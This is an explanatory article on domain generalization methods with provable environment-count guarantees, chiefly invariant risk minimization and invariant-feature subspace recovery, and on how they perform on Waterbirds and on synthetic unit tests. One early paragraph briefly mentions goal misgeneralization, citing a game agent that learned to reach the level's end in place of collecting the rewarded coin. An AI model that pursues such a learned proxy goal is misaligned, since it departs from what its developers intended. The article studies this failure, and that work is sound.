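# How domain generalization methods with provable guarantees perform on pretrained features and standard benchmarks

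## What do few-environment guarantees promise?

Domain generalization trains a model on data from several sources so that it predicts well on a source it has never seen. For example, a diagnostic classifier might be trained on scans from four hospitals and then used at a fifth. Standard supervised learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. When they do not, a model that relied on a pattern peculiar to the training sources can fail badly on the new one. A few methods come with a proof that a limited number of sources is enough to prevent this. The proofs assume simple data, usually linear and Gaussian, but the methods would be used on photographs and text. The practical value of the proofs therefore depends on how well the methods perform on real benchmarks, after a trained neural network has turned each image or sentence into a vector of numbers.

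The Waterbirds dataset, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), illustrates the difficulty. It places photographs of birds on photographs of landscapes, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can classify nearly all the training images correctly from either the bird or the background. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained in the usual way, classified 97.3% of test images correctly when the test set had the same mix as the training set, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. Its training accuracy didn't reveal this weakness, because it had fitted every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land.

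This kind of ambiguity matters for AI systems because a system may learn a goal that differs from the intended one but produces the same behaviour in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game agent whose only reward was for collecting a coin, but which learned to go to the end of the level instead. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that training in a setting ambiguous between two goals can produce an agent with the wrong one.

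An *environment*, or domain, is one source of training or test data with its own distribution, such as photographs as opposed to sketches. An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the label in every environment, as a bird's shape presumably does. A *spurious feature*, such as the background, is one whose relation to the label changes between environments. A *group* is a combination of a label and a value of a spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land, the smallest of the four groups in the Waterbirds benchmark. In domain generalization, the test environment is new. Under *subpopulation shift*, the test data contain the same groups as the training data, in different proportions. Waterbirds is a benchmark for subpopulation shift, and the worst possible test set consists entirely of the group on which the classifier is least accurate. Researchers run the same methods on both kinds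 of problem. For Waterbirds, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, counted each background as an environment, which gives two environments and four groups.

### Four ways to train

*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the default method, pools all the training data and minimizes the average loss, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A rare group has little influence on this average. Pooling also discards the record of where each example came from. In an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), 80% of the cows pictured in one country stand in green pasture, and 90% of those in another do. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies. That variation is the evidence that the link is spurious, and it is lost when the two sets are pooled.

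*Reweighting* keeps the average but multiplies each example's loss by a weight, normally the inverse of the size of its group, so that the 56 waterbirds on land count for as much in total as the largest group. *GroupDRO* (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))].$$

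Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for the loss and $\hat P_g$ for the training examples in group $g$. Both methods need a group label for every training example, but not at test time. A large network can fit every training example, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves GroupDRO with no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues spent much of their paper on this problem and had to stop the network from fitting the data perfectly. With a heavy penalty on large weights, GroupDRO reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst) on Waterbirds in their 2019 experiments.

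*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, works with environments instead of groups. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on which a single classifier $w$ is optimal in every training environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

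where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. This is hard to optimize, so in practice they replace the constraint with a penalty that grows as $w$ moves away from being optimal in each environment.

In their toy regression, a cause $X_1$ produces $Y$, and $Y$ produces an effect $X_2$, with noise at each step. The variance of $X_1$, and of the noise in $Y$, is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, while predicting it from $X_2$ alone gives about 0.95 in one and 0.98 in the other. Given both variables, least squares puts nearly all the weight on $X_2$, because the effect tracks $Y$ more closely than the cause does. ERM does the same on the pooled data, so its predictions become inaccurate when something disturbs $X_2$ at test time. The only useful linear predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint uses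 $X_1$ and ignores $X_2$.

### The linear Gaussian model

Two environments were enough in that example because it has a single spurious variable. How the number grows when there are many is the question that Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski took up in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), and most later guarantees use their data model or a close relative of it. A label $y$ is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. Given the label, nature draws two sets of hidden features and mixes them into the observed input $x$:

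$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e).$$

The vector $z_c$ holds the invariant features, whose mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment. The vector $z_e$ holds the $d_s$ spurious features, whose mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. A spurious feature may go up with the label in one environment and down in another. The mixing function $f$ is injective, meaning that different hidden features always give different inputs. For the positive results, $f$ is also linear. The learner receives $x$, $y$ and the index of the environment, but never the hidden features.

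The target is the *optimal invariant predictor*, the best classifier that uses only $z_c$. In this model it is a logistic regression with weights $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$ on the invariant features and zero on the spurious ones. It is usually less accurate in each training environment than a classifier that also uses $z_e$, but it has the lowest worst-case loss when $\mu_e$ can take any value at test time. Someone who expects the new environment to resemble the training environments may reasonably prefer the classifier that uses both.

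Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume infinitely many samples from each training environment, so means and covariances are known exactly and any failure comes from the method itself. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) still makes this assumption, with a finite number of environments and unlimited data in each. Since sample size is unlimited, the only quantity left to count is the number of training environments, $E$. A method's *environment complexity* is the number of environments it needs to find the optimal invariant predictor.

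IRM needs $d_s + 1$ training environments, and a small example shows why. Take two spurious features, each with variance 1, and two training environments. The spurious mean is $(2, 0)$ in the first environment and $(0, 2)$ in the second, so a different feature tracks the label in each. Neither feature is stable on its own, but their sum has mean $2y$ and variance 2 in both environments. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both, and IRM cannot rule it out. With balanced labels, that classifier is right about 92% of the time in training, but wrong about 92% of the time in a new environment with spurious mean $(-1, -1)$. Adding a third training environment with mean $(1, 3)$ rules out the sum, because its best coefficient there is twice as large. No other combination of the two features has the same optimal classifier in all three environments.

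The same argument applies in general. To pass as invariant, a combination of spurious features must satisfy one equation per environment, and it has $d_s$ adjustable coefficients. Some combination therefore succeeds whenever $E \le d_s$. Worse, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that for every such $E$, even $E = d_s$, adding this combination to the invariant features gives strictly lower training loss than the optimal invariant predictor. A perfect optimizer of the IRM objective would therefore choose the wrong predictor.

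Standard benchmarks probably have too few environments to meet this requirement. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2022) notes that the image datasets PACS, VLCS and DomainNet have four to six environments each, while differences in style, such as those between photographs and sketches, probably have many dimensions. Setting one environment aside for testing leaves at most five, which is enough for IRM's guarantee only if the spurious variation has four dimensions or fewer. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need fewer environments.

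### The guarantees compared

Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), which finds the spurious directions from class means (ISR-Mean) or covariances (ISR-Cov) and fits an ordinary classifier after removing them. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) added a version for more than two classes. Chen's iterative feature matching repeatedly discards directions whose covariance differs between environments. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) introduced domain-adjusted regression (DARE), which rescales each environment's features separately and then fits one constrained linear predictor.

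| Method | Source of the proof | Training environments needed | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020 | $d_s + 1$ | Spurious means in general position; a mild condition on the variances; the optimizer reaches the global optimum |
| ISR-Mean | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | $d_s + 1$ | Spurious means in general position |
| ISR-Cov | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 2 | The spurious variance differs between two environments |
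| ISR-Multiclass | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | $\lceil d_s/k \rceil + 1$ for $k$ classes | The means of different classes and environments supply enough separate directions |
| Iterative feature matching | Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Order $\log d_s$ | Each environment's spurious covariance contains a random perturbation; success has high probability |
| DARE | Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2022 | The rank of the variation in environment means; below it, a bound on excess risk | A different data model, with a separate linear distortion in each environment |

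"General position" means that no environment's spurious mean is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. Three means on one line would violate it. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy the condition with probability one, so it rules out almost no cases within the model.

With 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, the table gives 101 environments for IRM and for ISR-Mean, 11 for ISR-Multiclass and 2 for ISR-Cov. The counts differ because the methods extract different amounts of information from each environment. Subtracting the positive class's mean in one environment from its mean in another cancels the invariant part and leaves a purely spurious direction. $E$ environments give $E - 1$ such directions, and ISR-Mean needs $d_s$ of them. ISR-Mean therefore needs as many environments as IRM, but it drops the condition on the variances,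 and its steps are an eigendecomposition and a convex fit, both of which a computer can solve exactly. IRM's guarantee assumes that the global optimum of a non-convex problem has been found.

With $k$ classes, each new environment adds $k$ such directions, so the formula divides by $k$. For two classes, it gives about half of $d_s$, whereas ISR-Mean requires $d_s + 1$ environments. The counts differ because the original model makes the two class means exact opposites, $+\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, so the second class adds no new direction. Wang and colleagues removed that symmetry in 2023.

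ISR-Cov needs only two environments. No method could work with fewer, because a single environment gives no way to tell spurious features from invariant ones. The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that all spurious features in an environment share one variance, $\sigma_e^2$. When $\sigma_e^2$ differs between the two environments, the variance changes along every spurious direction, so subtracting one covariance matrix from the other reveals all these directions. If a spurious direction had the same variance in both environments, the subtraction would miss it and the classifier would still use it.

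Chen and colleagues allow the spurious covariance to be almost any matrix, as long as it includes some randomness in every environment. Their algorithm removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions with each fresh batch of environments, so the number of batches grows with the logarithm of $d_s$. ERM and IRM can fail on the same data with $d_s$ environments or fewer. But the theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't show whether 100 dimensions require ten environments or several hundred. Chen and colleagues also mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under their assumption, but they reject it as "extremely brittle" because it depends on details such as exact Gaussianity. Wang and colleagues noted that an earlier draft of Chen's paper had an algorithm similar to ISR-Cov in an appendix. If that is the algorithm Chen and colleagues call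 brittle, which seems likely, the criticism applies to the most striking row of the table.

DARE is harder to compare because its model differs. The label depends on hidden features in the same way everywhere, and each environment shifts those features and distorts them with its own linear map. Once $E$ reaches the rank of the variation in the environment means (the number of independent directions in which they differ), DARE exactly recovers the predictor with the best worst-case risk. When that rank equals $d_s$, DARE needs one environment fewer than IRM. DARE also has a new kind of guarantee for fewer environments. From $E = r$ onwards, the extra risk shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{r/E}$, where $r$ is an *effective rank* that stays small when a few directions account for most of the variation. Real environments plausibly differ mostly in a few directions, so this may be the most usable guarantee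 of the six. However, the bound also contains a factor that grows without limit as two eigenvalues of the variation approach each other, so it can be very loose.

### What the counts depend on

The linear count does not depend on Gaussian noise. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proves a guarantee for a relative of IRM that assumes linear mixing and more than $d_s$ environments, but not Gaussian features or binary labels. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) drops the structural assumptions and assumes only that some classifier in the class under consideration has tolerable error, for instance below 30%, in every domain. A learner then needs a number of randomly drawn domains that is at most roughly proportional to the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how rich a set of classifiers is. For linear classifiers, the VC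 dimension is the number of input features plus one, so this upper bound grows with all the features, spurious or not, although the true number of domains needed can be far smaller when the domains resemble one another. The guarantee is also weaker than invariance, because it covers only tolerable error on most new domains from the same distribution of domains and gives no protection against a domain in which the spurious correlations have been deliberately reversed.

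The linearity assumption matters more than the Gaussian noise assumption. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied their model with a non-linear $f$ and a non-linear representation, and constructed a predictor that almost perfectly satisfies the practical version of IRM. It agrees with the optimal invariant predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, and that fraction shrinks exponentially as $d_s$ grows. But in a test environment whose spurious mean is far enough from all the training means, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If that environment reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, the predictor's accuracy falls almost to zero. Adding training environments helps only if they nearly cover the range of possible environments, and in that case ERM would do about as well.

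## How is a method proved for linear Gaussian data applied to a trained network?

The pixels of a photograph are not a linear mixture of bird features and background features, so a guarantee for linear data does not cover a classifier trained on pixels. Wang and colleagues therefore use a trained neural network to turn each image or sentence into a vector of features, which invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR) treats as the input $x$ of the linear Gaussian model. The network doesn't have to separate invariant features from spurious ones, because ISR does that. But the proof applies only if the network's output is a linear function of both kinds of features, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

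ISR-Mean looks for the spurious directions in class means, and ISR-Cov looks for them in class covariances.

### ISR-Mean

Linear mixing means that $x = Az_c + Bz_e$, where $z_c$ contains the invariant features and $z_e$ the spurious ones. Changing an invariant feature moves $x$ along a column of $A$, and changing a spurious feature moves it along a column of $B$. The proof assumes that $x$ has exactly $d_c + d_s$ dimensions, where $d_c$ is the number of invariant features and $d_s$ is the number of spurious features.

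The algorithm starts by averaging the positive examples in each training environment. With unlimited data, the average in environment $e$ is

$$\bar x_e = A\mu_c + B\mu_e.$$

The method uses one class at a time because the two classes have opposite means in this model. With balanced classes, averaging over both would give zero in every environment and provide no useful information.

The next step is a principal component analysis (PCA) of these $E$ averages. PCA subtracts their overall mean and then finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the points vary along each. The subtraction cancels the invariant part $A\mu_c$ and leaves $B(\mu_e - \bar\mu)$, where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the spurious means. PCA then computes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the matrix

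$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} B(\mu_e-\bar\mu)(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^\top B^\top.$$

Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the class mean along that direction from one environment to another.

The invariant directions are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. The variance along a unit vector $p$ is the average of the squares $(p^\top B(\mu_e - \bar\mu))^2$, so it is zero only when every square is zero. With more than $d_s$ environments in general position, the vectors $\mu_e - \bar\mu$ span all the spurious dimensions, so the squares are all zero only if $p^\top B = 0$. Then $p^\top x = p^\top A z_c$, which depends only on the invariant features. There are exactly $d_c$ independent directions of this kind, and together they preserve all the information in $z_c$.

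ISR-Mean keeps those $d_c$ directions, projects all the training data onto them, pools the environments and fits a logistic regression. This last step is plain ERM, and it finds the optimal invariant predictor because the projected data no longer contain spurious features.

The directions that ISR-Mean keeps may differ from the columns of $A$. Suppose the learner observes $x_1 = z_c + z_e$ and $x_2 = z_e$. In the positive class, the invariant feature $z_c has mean 1 in both environments, while the spurious feature $z_e$ has mean 3 in one and 1 in the other. The mean of $(x_1, x_2)$ is then $(4, 3)$ in the first environment and $(2, 1)$ in the second. Both coordinates change, so neither is invariant. The means differ along $(1, 1)$, so ISR-Mean keeps the perpendicular direction, which gives $x_1 - x_2 = z_c$.

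### An example with one environment too few

To simplify the arithmetic, let the mixing be the identity, so the learner observes the features directly. Let every feature have variance 1 within each class, and let the classes be equally common. A linear classifier with weights $w$ and no intercept is then correct with probability $\Phi(w^\top \mu / \lVert w \rVert)$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the positive class and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Chen and colleagues use a more general version of this formula to prove that ERM can fail.

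In an example with one invariant and one spurious feature, the positive class has mean $(1, 3)$ in environment 1 and $(1, 1)$ in environment 2. Subtracting their average, $(1, 2)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so $\hat\Sigma$ has eigenvalue 1 along the spurious axis and 0 along the invariant axis. ISR-Mean therefore drops the spurious feature and classifies by the sign of the invariant one, which is right 84% of the time in any environment. A least-squares classifier trained on the pooled data weights the two features equally. It is right about 96% of the time in training, but only 8% of the time if the spurious mean in environment 1 then changes from 3 to $-3$.

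With a second spurious feature and still two environments, $E = d_s = 2$. If the positive-class means are $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$, they differ by $(0, 2, -1)$, which is the only direction with a positive eigenvalue. Two directions perpendicular to it have eigenvalue zero. One is the invariant axis $(1, 0, 0)$, and the other is $(0, 1, 2)$, which combines only spurious features. Along this second direction, scaled to unit length, the positive class has mean $3/\sqrt5 \approx 1.34$ in both environments, so ISR-Mean cannot distinguish it from an invariant direction.

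A classifier fitted to both remaining directions is right about 95% of the time in each training environment. If the spurious mean of environment 1 flips to $(-3, 0)$, the classifier's accuracy falls to about 32%, while the invariant predictor would still be right 84% of the time. Neither training accuracy nor a comparison between the two environments reveals this weakness, because the classifier does equally well in both.

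The 2022 algorithm is even less predictable in this situation. It keeps the $d_c$ eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues. Here $d_c$ is one, but two eigenvectors are tied at zero, so the numerical routine could return the invariant direction, the spurious one or any combination of them. In the 2023 extension, Wang and colleagues reformulated the step and explicitly considered the case $E \le d_s$. They recommend removing only the directions along which the means vary and keeping the rest. This rule produced the 95% and 32% figures. In this model it never discards an invariant feature, but it keeps any spurious direction along which the means don't vary across the environments.

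Adding a third environment fixes the example if its mean is not on the line through the other two means. If the third mean is $(1, 1, 2)$, the mean along the direction $(0, 1, 2)$ rises from 1.34 to 2.24, so that direction's eigenvalue becomes positive and ISR-Mean removes the direction. A third mean of $(1, -1, 2)$ would not help, even though it reverses the sign of one spurious feature, because all three means would lie on one line.

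The negative class can sometimes replace the missing environment, but not in the original model, where its means mirror the positive ones. If the negative means were instead $(-1, -3, 0)$ and $(-1, -2, -2)$, they would differ by $(0, -1, 2)$. This is linearly independent of $(0, 2, -1)$, so the two differences together would span both spurious features. ISR-Multiclass uses this by running PCA separately for each class, collecting the $E - 1$ leading directions from each, and removing the space they span together.

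### ISR-Cov

ISR-Cov replaces the class means with class covariances. In the linear Gaussian model, the positive examples in environment $e$ have covariance

$$\Sigma_e = \sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top.$$

The algorithm selects two environments whose covariances differ and subtracts one from the other. The invariant term cancels, which leaves

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\, BB^\top.$$

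Along a unit vector $p$, this difference equals $(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\lVert B^\top p\rVert^2$. If the two spurious variances differ, it is zero exactly when $B^\top p = 0$, the same condition as before. ISR-Cov computes the eigenvectors of the difference, keeps the $d_c$ whose eigenvalues are smallest in absolute value, and fits a linear classifier as ISR-Mean does. It uses absolute values because the nonzero eigenvalues are negative when the second environment has the larger spurious variance.

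ISR-Cov needs only two environments because the difference between two covariances is a matrix, which can reveal every spurious direction at once, whereas the difference between two means is a single vector. In the example with means $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$, suppose the spurious variance is 1 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2. The covariance matrices are then diagonal, with entries $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 4, 4)$. Their difference has eigenvalues 0, $-3$ and $-3$, and the only direction with eigenvalue zero is the invariant axis. ISR-Cov removes $(0, 1, 2)$ along with the other spurious direction and reaches the invariant predictor's 84%. Another hundred spurious features with the same variances would add a hundred eigenvalues of $-3$ and require no more environments. If the variances are equal across environments, as in the original example, the difference is a matrix of zeros and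 ISR-Cov cannot distinguish the invariant axis from the spurious directions.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm that they call brittle and that is essentially ISR-Cov. Their version computes the classifier directly from the projected mean and covariance instead of fitting a logistic regression, and its proof makes a different assumption about the spurious covariances. Neither assumption implies the other, but each ensures that the difference between the two spurious covariance matrices is invertible, which the subtraction requires.

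Chen and colleagues also object that the procedure does not extend to other settings, whereas distribution matching works with general network architectures. Running ISR-Cov on network features is an attempt at such an extension.

Finite data are also a problem, because sampling noise makes even the invariant eigenvalues differ from zero. With 100 positive examples in each of two environments, two estimates of a true variance of 1 differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.2, which would hide a real gap of 0.1 between the spurious variances. With 10,000 examples in each, the standard deviation falls to 0.02 and the gap is easy to detect. Wang and colleagues therefore use a more robust version in their experiments, which runs the subtraction on many pairs of environments and takes a kind of average, called a flag mean, of the resulting subspaces. The averaging can't help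 on a dataset with two environments, because they form only one pair.

### Running ISR on network features

For real data, Wang and colleagues started with an already trained network. They used ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognize hair colour and the environment is the person's gender. They used the language model BERT for MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence may contradict the other. Its environment is the presence or absence of negation words such as "never". They trained each network with ERM, reweighting or GroupDRO, using the code and hyperparameters of Sagawa and colleagues.

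They then freeze the network, run every training example through it, and record the activations of a hidden layer, which for ResNet-50 form a vector of 2,048 numbers. They typically use PCA to reduce the dimension of these vectors. This PCA is separate from the one inside ISR-Mean. It is applied to the individual examples' vectors, ignoring class and environment, and drops directions in which they hardly vary. ISR then runs on the reduced vectors, and its classifier replaces the network's final linear layer.

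The replacement adds no computation at test time. The reduction, the projection and the new classifier are all linear, so they combine into a single set of weights and an intercept, the same form as the layer they replace. Test images don't need environment labels. Training uses environment labels only to estimate means or covariances. The final fit uses only class labels, so it can include examples whose environment is unknown.

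The same procedure works with a network that was never trained on the task. Wang and colleagues applied ISR to the frozen features of CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, in place of linear probing, which trains a new linear classifier on those features. The features cannot have adapted to the spurious correlation in the Waterbirds training set, though they may well encode backgrounds for other reasons.

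With two environments, ISR-Mean applies PCA to only two points, so it finds a single direction, the line between them. On Waterbirds, if waterbirds are the positive class, ISR-Mean subtracts the average feature vector of waterbirds on land from that of waterbirds on water and suppresses the resulting direction. That direction should correspond to the background, since both averages are over the same bird class.

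However, the land average comes from only 56 images, which helps explain why it is useful to reduce the dimension first. Suppose that all 2,048 features varied independently among these images with standard deviation $s$. The estimated mean would then be about $\sqrt{2048/56}\,s \approx 6s$ from the true mean. If the true means were also $6s$ apart, the estimated direction would be about 45 degrees off. Reducing the data to 100 dimensions while preserving the true difference would cut the error to about $1.3s$ and the angle to about 13 degrees. Real features are correlated, and Wang and colleagues note that the training features usually lie close to a subspace, so the error without the reduction is probably smaller than calculated here.

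ISR-Cov has more to estimate because it uses covariance matrices. A covariance matrix from 56 images has at most 55 non-zero eigenvalues, so in 2,048 dimensions it would show no variation in most directions. If the other environment has many more images, its covariance matrix would show variation in some of those directions. Subtracting one matrix from the other would then leave a difference that looks like a spurious feature but comes from the shortage of data.

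### Departures from the theorem

An appendix to the 2022 paper describes how the procedure used on these three datasets differs from the algorithm in the proof. The 2023 paper repeats this description.

| | Algorithm in the proof | Procedure on real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Input | All the dimensions of $x$ | Features after PCA, in most cases |
| Spurious directions in ISR-Mean | $d_s$, with more than $d_s$ environments | Assumed to be 1, because $E = 2$ |
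| Spurious directions in ISR-Cov | $d_s$, equal to the number of non-zero eigenvalues | A hyperparameter |
| Treatment of those directions | Removed | Scaled down |
| Final classifier | A new linear classifier | A new logistic regression or, in some cases, an adaptation of the network's original classifier |

The assumption that $d_s = 1$ comes from the number of environments, not from the features. ISR-Mean can find at most $E - 1$ spurious directions, and all three datasets have two environments. If the network encodes background in two or more independent directions, the theorem does not apply, and the classifier may keep a direction like $(0, 1, 2)$ in the example.

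ISR-Cov has no such limit, but it requires choosing how many spurious directions to remove. In the proof, some eigenvalues are exactly zero and the rest are not, which reveals the number of spurious directions. The eigenvalues computed from real features may not separate this clearly. Removing too few directions leaves spurious features in place, while removing too many starts to suppress features that identify the bird.

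Wang and colleagues call their scaling procedure "equivalent" to the original, but in general the two agree fully only when the scaling factor is zero. If a spurious feature is shrunk to a tenth of its size, a logistic regression with no penalty on its weights can give that feature ten times the weight. On Gaussian data it would do exactly that, and its predictions would be the same as without scaling. A nonzero scaling factor therefore reduces the use of the spurious feature only when the weights are penalized. Under the usual penalty on squared weights, shrinking a feature to a tenth of its size means that the same effect on the predictions incurs a hundred times the penalty. The logistic regression in scikit-learn, the software library that Wang and colleagues used, applies such a penalty by default. How much of the spurious feature survives then depends on both the scaling factor and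 the strength of the penalty, and neither appears in the theorem.

When the original classifier is kept, its weights do not adjust to the scaling, so scaling a feature directly changes how much it contributes to the prediction. In the two-feature example, the least-squares classifier gives both features equal weight. Multiplying the spurious feature by a factor between 0 and 1 reduces its contribution in the same proportion.

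| Scaling factor | Average accuracy in training environments | Accuracy when environment 1's spurious mean flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 96% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 76% |
| 0 (removal) | 84% | 84% |

Halving the spurious feature lowers training accuracy by about one percentage point and leaves the classifier wrong two times out of three after the flip. In this example, only near-complete removal gives real protection. A milder factor can still be sensible on real features if the estimated direction is partly wrong, because removing that direction entirely would also discard useful information.

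Keeping the original classifier has another drawback, because the proof relies on a fresh fit to find the best weights for the invariant features. In the example, the old weights are right because there is only one invariant feature and only its sign matters. With several correlated features, the original weights may partly complement the spurious feature, so they may not be the best ones once that feature is removed.

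### The data behind the choices

In the theorem, the training environments alone determine the classifier. In practice, someone also has to choose the number of PCA dimensions, the scaling factor, the penalty, whether to refit the classifier and, for ISR-Cov, the number of spurious directions. The table of scaling factors shows that the data used to make these choices matter. Choosing the factor by average accuracy on data like the training set would leave the spurious feature untouched, with an accuracy of 96%. Choosing it on data where the spurious correlation fails would remove the feature, but those data provide information that the theorem says can be learned from the training environments alone.

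Wang and colleagues stopped training both the ERM and GroupDRO networks at the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data. Even the ERM networks therefore benefited from group labels before ISR was applied.

Wang and colleagues are less clear about how they chose ISR's own settings. For the synthetic tests, they chose hyperparameters by the average error on held-out data from all the training environments, which is consistent with the theorem. For Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, they don't specify in the main text or the appendix which data they used to choose the scaling factor or the number of directions for ISR-Cov, and they refer readers to the released code for further details. In the 2023 paper, they report tuning both the number of directions and the amount of scaling on the validation set for one regression dataset, in which a network predicts the rotation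 of pictures of clothing and colour is the spurious feature. This is ordinary practice, and they may well have done the same for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI.

If they did, and judged the settings by worst-group accuracy as they had judged the networks, ISR used group labels both to find the spurious directions and to decide how strongly to suppress them. ISR-Cov would have gained more from this than ISR-Mean, because its number of directions could be tuned, while ISR-Mean's was fixed at one.

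## Do the methods work when the data fit the theory?

When a method performs poorly on real features, the cause could be the method itself or data that break its assumptions. Synthetic data rule out the second explanation, because the experimenter generates the invariant and spurious features to fit the assumptions and knows the best predictor in advance. Experiments on such data can then test whether guarantees proved for unlimited data hold with finite samples.

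### The Linear Unit-Tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) introduces six small problems for this purpose. By default, each has five invariant and five spurious dimensions and 10,000 examples per environment. Three are basic, and the other three are "scrambled" versions that randomly rotate the features so that no single coordinate is invariant.

At test time, Aubin and colleagues shuffle the spurious features across examples. This breaks the link between those features and the label, so a classifier that relies on them entirely performs at roughly chance level. Chen and colleagues' theorem on ERM uses a harsher test, in which the link is reversed. Aubin and colleagues compare methods with an *oracle*, which is ERM trained on data whose spurious features are already shuffled.

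| Problem, with three training environments | ERM | IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1: regression, squared error in the third environment | 24.2 | 21.3 | 19.9 |
| Example 2: cows and camels, classification error | 40–47% | 42–50% | 0% |
| Example 3: small invariant margin, classification error | 47–48% | 48–49% | 0% |

Example 3 is the closest to the linear Gaussian model. Each invariant feature has mean 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, while the spurious means are typically several times larger and change with the environment. With three environments, IRM does no better than ERM, as the theory predicts, since five spurious dimensions ($d_s = 5$) require six environments. When Aubin and colleagues varied the number of environments from 2 to 10, IRM approached the oracle at about six. In Example 1, IRM came fairly close to the oracle with only three environments, which differ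 only in the size of the noise. The requirement of $d_s + 1$ environments is therefore specific to a particular data model.

Wang and colleagues ran ISR on the four classification problems with 50 random seeds. On both versions of Example 3, ISR-Mean matched the oracle once $E$ exceeded 5. They report that IRM needed more environments to do so. Their IRM results for this problem come from Aubin's experiments, so the two papers differ here only in how close to the oracle IRM must be to count as matching it.

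Example 3 can't properly test ISR-Cov because its features have the same variance in every environment. Wang and colleagues therefore made a variant in which the spurious noise differs between environments. ISR-Cov then matched the oracle with only two environments, while the other methods did about as well as before. These conditions favor ISR-Cov, though, because each environment has about 5,000 positive examples, compared with 56 images in the smallest Waterbirds group, and the true spurious variances can differ several-fold.

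IRM fails for a different reason in Example 2. Between 95% and 99% of the animals appear on their usual background, and the animal features are a hundredth the size of the background features. A classifier that uses only the animal can be perfect, but it needs very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach. Using only the background already gives a low training loss, so IRM's penalty has little effect. Aubin and colleagues measured IRM's errors on the shuffled test examples as 43%, 50% and 42% in the three environments, which are exactly the errors a classifier that used only the background would make.

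Both versions of ISR matched the oracle on Example 2 with few environments, probably because grass and sand are opposite points in the feature space. The class means for different environments therefore lie on one line, and the background predicts the label only along that line. Two environments are enough in principle to find that line. The means violate the general-position condition, but ISR still works because the other spurious directions contain only noise.

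The comparison between ISR and IRM somewhat favours ISR. ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov take the number of invariant dimensions as an input, while IRM does not. Both papers also use validation error in the training environments to choose hyperparameters. The spurious features still help in those environments, so this selection rule tends to select a weak IRM penalty. ISR is less vulnerable to the rule because it removes the spurious directions before fitting the classifier.

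Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, found that the practical version of IRM can also become unstable when the optimal regressor changes slightly. It can then generalize to new environments worse than ERM does.

Wang and colleagues found that IRM did worse than ERM in a regression test they designed for ISR-Regression. This method runs PCA on the overall mean of each environment because a continuous label has no classes. Its proof requires $d_s + 1$ environments, where $d_s$ is the number of spurious dimensions. With three spurious dimensions, ISR-Regression matched the oracle at four environments, as predicted. When there were at least as many spurious dimensions as invariant ones, it could do slightly worse than the oracle with $d_s + 1$ environments. With fewer environments, it still had a lower error than ERM or IRM.

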